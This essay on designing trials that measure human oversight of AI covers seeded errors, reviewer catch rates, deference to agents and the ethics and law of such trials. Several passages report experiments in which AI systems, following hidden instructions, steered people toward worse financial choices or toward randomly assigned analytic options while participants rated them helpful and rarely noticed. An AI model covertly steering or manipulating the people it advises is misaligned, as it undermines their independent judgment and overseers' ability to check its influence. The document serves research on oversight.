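Airports have used a version of this method, called threat image projection, for decades. As a passenger's bag goes through the X-ray machine, the software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture on the screen. The software records whether the screener marks the bag as suspicious, and a message then reveals that the threat was artificial. The screener can look at the bag again without the added image. Like people overseeing an AI, screeners have to stay alert for something that rarely appears.

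The frequency of these images matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Later research found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed in 2013 that radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast-screening service, slowly enough to leave the overall cancer rate almost unchanged. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

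### How seeding changes what people expect

Adding 200 seeded errors to 2,000 ordinary cases raises the error rate from 1% to 10%. Reviewers will soon notice that the AI seems to be wrong more often, and they may start to override it more readily. Suppose the catch rate rises from 70% to 84% while the false-override rate rises from 5% to 12%. Signal detection theory, which separates the ability to spot errors from the willingness to report them, measures that ability as:

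*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a percentage into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The result is 2.17 both before and after the change. The reviewers have become more suspicious but no better at telling the AI's errors from its correct outputs, and their catch rate will probably fall again once the seeding stops.

Spreading the seeded errors thinly reduces this problem. To keep the overall error rate at 2%, researchers would have to mix 200 seeded errors with about 19,600 ordinary cases. Those cases would contain nearly 200 natural errors, so seeding would no longer provide many more errors to study. Seeding would still save the researchers from establishing the right answer in all 19,600 cases.

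The seeded errors must also be about as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose 80% of an AI's errors are subtle and staff catch half of these, while the other 20% are blatant and staff catch 95% of them. The true catch rate is 59%. If researchers seed equal numbers of subtle and blatant errors, they will measure 72.5%. The simplest way to get a realistic mixture is to reuse the AI's past mistakes. Researchers should also plant some correct outputs, as Evans and her colleagues did with healthy women's scans. Otherwise, staff who learn to recognise a planted case will know that its answer is wrong.

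Some organisations may want to seed errors permanently to keep reviewers alert. A trial can test whether this works by randomly assigning reviewers to see seeded errors often or rarely, then comparing how many natural errors each group catches. Reviewers in both groups should know that some errors are seeded, though knowing this may make them more careful.

### Keeping seeded errors away from real decisions

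A seeded error can hurt someone if the overseer misses it. The safest method is to use fictional or closed cases, so that an approval has no consequences. A hospital could add an old scan with a known diagnosis to a radiologist's queue and prevent the resulting report from entering any patient's record.

Seeding a wrong output in a live case is riskier because it may replace a genuine warning. If researchers do this, the software should hold the decision until it has revealed the error, shown the AI's real output and let the reviewer decide again. An order with a seeded drug dose, for example, must not reach the pharmacy before then, even if the software crashes. Even a brief delay could be dangerous in emergency care, so researchers should not seed errors in live cases there.

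Someone outside the review team should check every day that the number of errors removed matches the number planted, and should have the authority to stop the trial. The organisation also has to delete the seeded cases from its billing records, its performance statistics and any data it uses to retrain the AI. It's wise to rehearse the whole process with harmless mistakes, such as a misspelt street name, before planting anything that could cause injury.

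### Physicians and a failing AI

Researchers can make the AI fail much more dramatically in a laboratory. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. All 48 learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

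Each participant heard four blocks of ten sounds. The researchers scripted the AI's recommendations so that its accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and then 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a sign that something was wrong. A random half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which aims to make people think for themselves.

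Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the catch rate. The reported spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 66%.

In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten and participants were right about eight times, so they made its results worse. The AI made only one error in that block, so participants must have overridden between 10% of its correct answers, if everyone missed the error, and 21%, if everyone caught it. They also accepted bad advice when the AI was unreliable.

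Answering first did not help overall. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference has a standard error of about seven points, so chance could explain it. But the answers people gave before seeing the AI's were about as accurate in the last block as in earlier ones, so many participants had the right answer and then gave it up. This steady accuracy also suggests that the mismatched pictures didn't make the sounds much harder to classify.

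Only 12.5% of participants volunteered that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Their average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own answers began to fall sooner than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

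The experiment has limits. Every participant went through the blocks in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed to the decline. Half of the sounds were abnormal, there was no patient to examine, and few real systems go from 90% accuracy to 0% within 40 cases. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although adjusting for experience did not change the conclusions.

A field version could not let a live AI deteriorate like this, but researchers could add old recordings with confirmed diagnoses to the queue of a service where doctors assess heart sounds remotely. They could then raise the share of wrong AI answers on those recordings from, say, 1% to 5%. The increase should begin on a randomly chosen date for each doctor, so that it doesn't coincide with fatigue or growing experience. The trial would measure how many errors doctors catch and how long it takes anyone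 to report that the AI has changed.

Individual doctors may have little chance of noticing such a change. A doctor who reviews 20 recordings a day and catches 70% of the errors would correct fewer than one a week at first, and three or four a week after the increase. She could easily attribute the difference to chance. Across 50 such doctors, daily corrections would rise from about seven to 35. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor AI systems centrally rather than rely on each doctor to detect a malfunction. A trial could test central monitoring by introducing it at a randomly chosen half of the sites.

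### An agent with randomly assigned opinions

Some decisions have no right answer, so a trial cannot count errors in them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026, tested how far people defer to an AI agent on such decisions. Fifty specialists in causal inference worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They then had to recommend either expanding the programme or ending it.

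*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that participants faced, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure a farm's productivity by its yield per hectare or relative to its operating costs. The others concerned the statistical method, which farms to include, and whether large farms should count for more than small ones. A separate coin flip for each participant and choice determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and participants did not know that its preference was random.

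Participants followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Experience did not reliably protect them, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Among participants who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which chance could explain (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Someone who reviewed only the finished report might therefore find no mistakes in it and never learn how much the agent had shaped its conclusion. The participants' explanations would not have helped much, since 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

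Following the agent wasn't necessarily a failure of oversight, because both options were reasonable. The agent also seems to have improved the work. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, though the coin flips did not decide which analyses used AI. Quality can therefore improve while independence declines, and a trial that measured only quality would miss the decline.

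KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes several limits. The researchers registered their plan after 17 participants had started. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew little about farming. The researchers had also told the agent to take sides. Yet an agent without such instructions was hardly neutral, since it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If two analysts consult the same agent, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either of them is right.

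A field version could use real projects, limited to choices where senior staff had agreed in advance that both options were acceptable. The agent would recommend one at random, so nobody would receive advice known to be bad. In another arm, it would present the best argument for each option, as Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest. Analysts would have to learn about the randomisation before their report reached a client, so that they could reconsider. To measure the catch rate as well, researchers could add closed projects in which one option later turned out to be wrong.

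People can also fail to notice outright bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted an AI about financial or emotional decisions. Two versions of the AI had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. In the financial scenarios, these versions shifted people's preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, but 87% and 79% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral version. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the catch rate.

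### People who approve an agent's work

No published field experiment seems to have measured how well people catch harmful actions when approving an AI agent's requests, or bugs when reviewing code written by an agent. The nearest evidence comes from small studies. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports one in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less. The study can't establish that delegating caused the invalid work, because it had only 20 participants and they chose how much to delegate.

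The amount of output makes careful checking difficult. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that in August, agents that staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. Reviewers in a trial should therefore have their normal workload, because unlimited time would allow a level of care that few workplaces could sustain. The results should include the time they spent.

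Harmful requests may also be very rare. If an agent asks its overseer for 500 approvals a week and one in 1,000 would cause harm, the overseer will see about 26 harmful requests in a year. The obvious solution is to seed the trial with harmful requests. This is relatively safe with software because researchers can run the agent in an isolated copy of the company's systems, where deleting a database affects nobody.

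For code review, a company could use bugs that its developers have already found and fixed. Researchers would put the faulty version back into a proposed change and block that change from entering the real product. They could randomly vary what reviewers see, for example the full code or only the agent's summary of it. They would measure the share of bugs caught, the share of sound changes rejected and the time per review. Reviewers should receive bugs from other teams' projects, because they may remember bugs from their own.

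Researchers also have to decide whether to count individual errors or whole tasks. Suppose an agent makes three mistakes during a task and the overseer has a 70% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. She will catch at least one of them 97% of the time, which is enough if she then stops the agent and rechecks all its work. If she corrects only the mistakes she notices and lets the agent carry on, at least one will get through in about two tasks out of three.

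## When is it ethical to withhold the AI, or to remove the human?

A trial of human oversight can put people at risk by withholding an AI that would have caught a person's mistake, or by removing a person who would have caught the AI's. Researchers usually defend withholding the AI by saying that nobody yet knows whether it helps. Removing the person needs a stronger defence, because the human check is normally already in place.

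The Ottawa Statement of 2012, the only international ethics guidance written specifically for cluster trials, makes 15 recommendations, reprinted in *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025). One is that a trial must not deprive the comparison group of effective care that its members would otherwise have received. A hospital that has never had an AI easily meets this condition, since patients in the comparison group get their usual care. A hospital that has used an AI for two years and switches it off for half of its patients meets it only if there is real doubt that the AI was helping.

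Another recommendation is that the benefits and harms of whatever the trial introduces must be consistent with competent practice. A trial that removes the radiologist introduces AI working alone, so the researchers have to show that a competent hospital could reasonably work that way.

### Whose uncertainty counts

Ethicists say a trial is justified by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among informed people about which arm is better. In an influential 1987 article, Benjamin Freedman argued that equipoise depends on uncertainty in the expert community rather than in each doctor. A doctor who is convinced that an AI works can therefore take part in a trial if well-informed colleagues disagree.

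Equipoise, meaning uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better, can remain after a regulator approves an AI. A regulator may approve fracture-detection software because it marks fractures accurately, but doctors could still ignore its correct marks or trust its wrong ones. A purchase is even weaker evidence that the software helps, because managers may have bought it to save money. If the law requires a human overseer, researchers can't remove her, even if experts doubt that she improves decisions. They can still compare different ways of overseeing the AI.

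Confidence that an AI helps is also an unreliable guide to whether it does. Developers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Penda's tool looked promising, but a randomised trial found no significant reduction in treatment failure.

People can also agree on all the evidence and still disagree about which arm is better. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the best system depended on how much worse a miss was than a false alarm. Experts can estimate the number of errors, but they have no special authority over how bad each error is. In *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015) note that researchers, clinicians, policymakers and participants may all judge an intervention differently. The people who would suffer the errors should therefore have a say in whether there is equipoise.

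Equipoise is harder to apply to policies than to drugs. Horn and colleagues, whom Goldstein and colleagues quote, warn of two mistakes. Nobody can test an existing policy by removing it if all such policies count as the standard of care. But if researchers treat every poorly tested policy as uncertain, they could remove protections that clearly work. Researchers could make either mistake with rules requiring a human signature, because organisations have rarely tested them.

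### Is a staged rollout fairer?

Researchers often say that a stepped-wedge trial is fairer than a parallel one because every site eventually gets the intervention. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, recommended it where people expect an intervention to do more good than harm, because they thought a parallel trial would then be unethical. Prost and colleagues found this kind of justification in 13 of 31 articles about stepped-wedge trials published between 2010 and 2014. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Robust Standardization in Stepped Wedge Designs*, still describe giving every site the intervention as an ethical advantage.

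The argument for a staged rollout assumes the benefit that the trial is supposed to test. Groot, Schers and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising personal continuity for older patients in general practice*, chose a staged rollout across 32 Dutch practices because they expected their toolkit to do more good than harm. The toolkit was meant to help older patients see a doctor who knew them, but it did not significantly change how patients rated the continuity of their care, possibly because practices only partly adopted it during the pandemic. An ineffective toolkit mainly wastes time, but an AI that misleads doctors could injure patients at every site. *Response adaptive intervention allocation in stepped‐wedge cluster randomized trials* summarises an objection by Kotz and colleagues that nobody should decide to give an intervention to every cluster before showing that it works.

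The philosopher Ariella Binik challenged the argument in 2019, asking why it is acceptable to make people wait for an effective treatment if it is wrong to deny it to them. She concluded that stepped-wedge trials are permissible but have no ethical advantage over other trials. She thinks it is wrong to delay an intervention for research if the evidence already suggests that it will probably do more good than harm. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, likewise argue that researchers can't justify delaying an intervention to measure its effect unless there is equipoise.

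In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the AI, but some patients are treated before their site does. In Houston, researchers staged the rollout to separate the software's effect from other efforts to speed up stroke treatment. A patient treated at the last hospital before it switched gained nothing from the later change. If a stepped-wedge trial takes longer than a parallel one, more patients may be treated without the AI.

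Gopichandran and colleagues defend the staged rollout as a compromise for interventions already known to work, but this doesn't answer Binik's question about why a delay is acceptable. Another defence is that the money often runs out after a parallel trial, so the comparison sites never get an intervention that worked. This is a real risk, but the organisers can set money aside for those sites in advance. Federico and colleagues, also quoted in the review of the Ottawa Statement, take the middle position that worries about denying people a benefit shouldn't be the only reason for choosing a stepped wedge.

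A staged rollout can also protect the later sites if the AI turns out to be harmful, because the organisers can stop before it reaches them. But they have to notice the harm, and the standard statistical model can give a positive estimate even after an early benefit has turned into harm, which would leave them with no reason to stop.

Binik's objection is convincing on fairness, and the better arguments for staging are practical. Sites may be more willing to join if they know they will eventually get the AI. If managers have already decided to install the AI everywhere, randomising the order also gives them far better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

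### Random order when supply is limited

Random assignment is easiest to justify when some people would have to wait anyway. If a training team can equip one hospital a month, the last of 12 hospitals waits 11 months whether managers draw lots or choose the order themselves. Drawing lots therefore doesn't lengthen the average wait. If the researchers ask the team to equip a hospital only every two months so they can collect more data, the last hospital waits 22 months, and the researchers have to justify the extra 11 months.

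A lottery also stops the best-connected hospitals from going first. Prost and colleagues accept that a lottery can reassure sites that the order is fair, but they don't accept that fairness can replace equipoise. A lottery is a fair way to share something scarce among people with similar claims to it. If one hospital has no radiologist at night and is clearly more likely to benefit, it should get the AI first, outside the randomised comparison.

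### Taking away a human check

Scarcity can also make it reasonable to remove a human check, for example if there are too few radiologists to read every scan twice. But the organisation usually saves money while patients or customers bear the risk, so the people who would be affected should help to set the margin in a non-inferiority trial, which is the largest increase in errors that would be acceptable.

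Keeping a human check can also do harm. Most of the judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and waiting for a reviewer can leave a patient without medicine. Equipoise about removing a check is therefore possible, but it should rest on evidence about that particular check. Shadow mode and paired judgments can supply some of this evidence before anyone loses protection. Organisations can then begin with decisions that are easy to reverse and remove review in stages, as Utah plans to do for repeat prescriptions.

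Some people want a human to decide even if the AI is equally accurate, so they can explain their circumstances to someone who can respond. An accuracy trial can't show that this wish is mistaken. Where possible, people in an AI-alone arm should be able to ask for a person without losing their place in the queue.

### Who has to consent

The Ottawa Statement counts people as research participants if an intervention targets them or their surroundings, if researchers interact with them to collect data, or if researchers obtain identifiable private information about them. Penda's clinical officers were participants because the trial gave or denied them the AI. Their patients were also participants because research assistants telephoned them.

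Participants must normally consent before the trial affects them. An ethics committee can waive consent only if the research would not be feasible with it and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life. Showing a risk score to a doctor who still examines every patient might qualify. Letting an AI prescribe medicines without review would be much harder to describe as minimal risk. A hospital director can agree to enrol the hospital but can't consent on behalf of its patients.

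Workers also need protection, because a trial of oversight may reveal who misses the most errors. Van der Graaf and colleagues argue that professionals shouldn't easily be able to refuse trials meant to improve patient care. Weijer and Taljaard reply that a study can harm employees too, for example by exposing poor performance. An employer can reasonably tell staff which software to use, but this doesn't give researchers a right to study each person's mistakes. If an ethics committee approves, researchers can tell staff that a study is under way without revealing exactly which behaviour they will measure.

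*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how UW Health handled consent in its trial of an AI scribe. Patients agreed to the recording as part of ordinary care, and practitioners agreed to take part in the research. The hospital had bought the licences for clinical use regardless of the trial, and its ethics board judged the study minimal risk.

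This arrangement suits an AI scribe whose notes a doctor can correct, but it would be a dangerous precedent for riskier systems. An organisation could buy an AI and then argue that only the data collection needs ethical review. Watson and colleagues make a similar argument about government health programmes, which they say would go ahead with or without the research. Weijer and Taljaard answer that a programme is no longer running as usual once researchers randomise who receives it. An ethics committee should therefore examine both the random assignment and the AI.

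Outside medicine, consent may be less meaningful. A defendant can't freely refuse a request from the court that is about to set bail, and few customers read the terms under which a company experiments on them. In such cases it matters more that both arms are lawful and that someone independent has reviewed the trial. A trial may also affect people who never enter it, such as a caller who waits longer because an AI's false alarm has sent the nearest ambulance elsewhere. Jonathan Kimmelman calls such people research bystanders and argues that they deserve protection too.

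Many stepped-wedge trials explain their design and consent decisions poorly. *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* (Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 trials published between 2016 and 2022. Only 40% explicitly justified randomising clusters and using a stepped wedge. Of the 135 that reported on patient consent, 55 had not obtained it, and 13 of those gave no reason. Only 32 trials mentioned health workers' consent.

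A revision of the Ottawa Statement was still in preparation when that review appeared in January 2026. Goldstein and colleagues identified 24 gaps to consider in the revision, including when professionals count as participants, when people may be enrolled unless they opt out, and how to undo a rollout that has gone wrong.

### Why people object to experiments

People may object more to a trial, even a well-justified one, than to imposing one of its arms on everyone. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety precautions and could print them on the doctors' badges or on a poster. People generally found either policy acceptable, but were more likely to object if the director randomly assigned patients to doctors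 with one or the other to find out which worked better.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn offered a simpler explanation, that people dislike an experiment only as much as they dislike its worse arm. Suppose half of the public rates the badge 5 out of 5 and the poster 2, and the other half does the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone rates the experiment the same as the policy they like less, it averages 2, even though nobody objects to experimenting as such.

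To test this, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked the same people to judge the two policies and the experiment, in five studies with 1,955 participants. Many approved of both policies but disapproved of the experiment. The simpler explanation therefore can't account for all the objections, though it may account for some. The participants were reacting to written scenarios, and patients in a real hospital might respond differently.

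A hospital may face less criticism for installing an untested AI everywhere than for testing it on half of its wards. The criticism doesn't show that the test is more dangerous, but some people may object because they distrust the organisers or don't want to be assigned at random, and managers shouldn't dismiss those concerns as a misunderstanding of statistics.

### What the EU's AI Act permits

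European Union law will soon limit which human checks a trial can remove. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, emergency dispatch and medicine. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people.

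These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) don't change the wording of Article 14, but they let the European Commission limit how far it applies to some products if other EU law protects people equally well.

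Articles 60 and 61 cover tests in real-world conditions before a high-risk system goes on the market. The briefing doesn't list them among the postponed rules, so they appear to have applied since 2 August 2026. Under the text adopted in 2024, a developer needs an approved testing plan, and a test can last up to six months, extendable once by another six. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. Participants must give informed consent beforehand, except in some law-enforcement tests, and may withdraw at any time.

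The current version, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, also covers AI in products such as medical devices. *Article 60a*, on the same site, lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including cars and aircraft.

The table applies these rules to the main trial designs. It does not cover the separate rules for medical research or data-protection law, which already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects.

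| Design | Test before the AI is on the market | Ordinary use once the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| People with the AI against people without it | Allowed with consent | Allowed, since the Act doesn't oblige anyone to use AI |
| Shadow mode | Allowed, but may still need a testing plan and consent | Allowed |
| Approval before the AI acts against a veto afterwards | Allowed if decisions are reversible | Generally allowed if the overseer can intervene effectively |
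| AI alone, with nobody able to intervene | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Article 61 has no general waiver of consent like the one in the Ottawa Statement. Switching a whole hospital to an AI that isn't yet on the market would therefore be difficult, because every participating patient would have to agree first. Article 60's time limit also rules out testing whether overseers stay alert over several years. Researchers can study that more easily with a system already on the market, to which Article 60 doesn't apply.

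### Protecting people during the trial

A trial needs rules for stopping early, and the researchers should write them before seeing any results. If they test for a difference five times and stop whenever it is significant at the 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. A common solution is to require much stronger evidence at the early checks. Stopping for harm can require less evidence than stopping for benefit, because wrongly stopping a useful AI for a few weeks is usually less serious than continuing with a dangerous one.

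An independent committee should see the interim results and have the power to stop the trial, because the AI's developer and the managers who bought it have too much to gain from continuing. *Deciphering assumptions about stepped wedge designs* (Doussau and Grady, 2016) examines staged rollouts for testing Ebola vaccines and argues that such trials may need interim analyses and stopping rules like any others. The organisers also need a plan for withdrawing the AI, since staff who have relied on it for months may not immediately work as well without it.

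Statistical monitoring can miss a problem that a person reading the records would notice. While UW Health was preparing its trial of an AI scribe, a change to its note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis coding from 79% to 35%. Staff found this by reviewing 797 visits by hand. Over the same period, the automated monitoring showed practitioners using the scribe less and spending about 26 more minutes a day on notes, but chance could explain both changes. After UW Health redesigned the template and retrained its staff, accuracy returned to 80%.

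The safest trials prevent the AI's mistakes from reaching anyone. In the Nigerian study, a physician treated every patient, so the study couldn't show how patients would fare on the AI's advice. If researchers remove the human check, they should pause the trial after any serious injury that a reviewer would probably have prevented, even if one case proves nothing statistically.

Seeded errors must not reach real decisions, and planting them deceives staff. Researchers should therefore tell reviewers beforehand that they will plant some errors, without saying when, and reveal each one soon afterwards. They shouldn't let managers use individual results for discipline or promotion.

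### A worked case

Suppose a hospital group runs 13 emergency departments and wants software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. The software did well on stored images, but nobody knows whether it helps doctors at work. The group can afford seven licences for the first year. One department has no radiologist at night, so it gets a licence outright. The researchers pair the other 12 departments by size and past performance, then draw lots within each pair to assign the remaining six licences.

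The doctor on duty reads each X-ray, with or without the software. In both arms, a radiologist who can't see the software's marks reads the same X-ray the next day, and the hospital calls back any patient whose fracture the doctor missed. This second reading limits the harm from a mistake and provides the trial's main outcome. The doctors consent to the research. Because the hospital already calls patients back in this way, an ethics committee might agree that the study poses minimal risk to patients and waive their individual consent. Notices in the waiting room would explain the study and how patients can keep their records out of it.

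Each department X-rays 5,000 patients a year for suspected fractures, and doctors miss a fracture in 1% of them. The comparison arm therefore has about 300 misses a year. If the software prevents a third of them, the trial has a nearly 90% chance of detecting the benefit, as long as the departments' true miss rates typically stay within about 0.1 percentage points of the rates predicted from their past records.

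After six months, the monitoring committee would expect about 150 misses in each arm if the software made no difference. The standard error of the difference between the arms would be about 19 misses. The committee could stop the trial for harm if the software arm had 39 more misses (about two standard errors), but could stop it for benefit only if that arm had 58 fewer (about three standard errors). It would also look at false alarms, since unnecessary plaster casts and repeat scans harm patients too.

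The ethics would change if the vendor offered enough licences for every department on the first day, because six departments would then be waiting only because of the trial. If the software works, a year's wait would lead to 100 more missed fractures among their patients, but if it increases misses by a third, the wait would prevent 100. Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that it works and a 20% chance that it does this much harm. Waiting would then lead to 60 more missed fractures on average.

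However, a trial that reliably identified a harmful system would prevent 200 extra misses a year across the 12 departments. With a 20% chance that the system is harmful, the expected benefit is 40 fewer misses a year, so after 18 months the trial would be expected to have prevented as many misses as it caused. But the patients harmed by the trial would not be the ones who benefit, and at odds of 80 to 20 the experts may no longer be in equipoise. The group would have a much weaker case for a year-long wait than when it had only seven licences.

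If the software proves useful, the group may next want to save radiologists' time by dropping the second reading when both the doctor and the software see no fracture. That would remove a check patients now have, so the first trial's approval shouldn't cover it. The group could begin with injured toes, where a short delay in diagnosis rarely does lasting damage, and leave out hips and children. For a randomly chosen half of these X-rays, the radiologist would read the image after a week instead of the next day. The hospital would still find the missed fractures, and it would learn how much harm the delay did before deciding whether to stop the second readings altogether.
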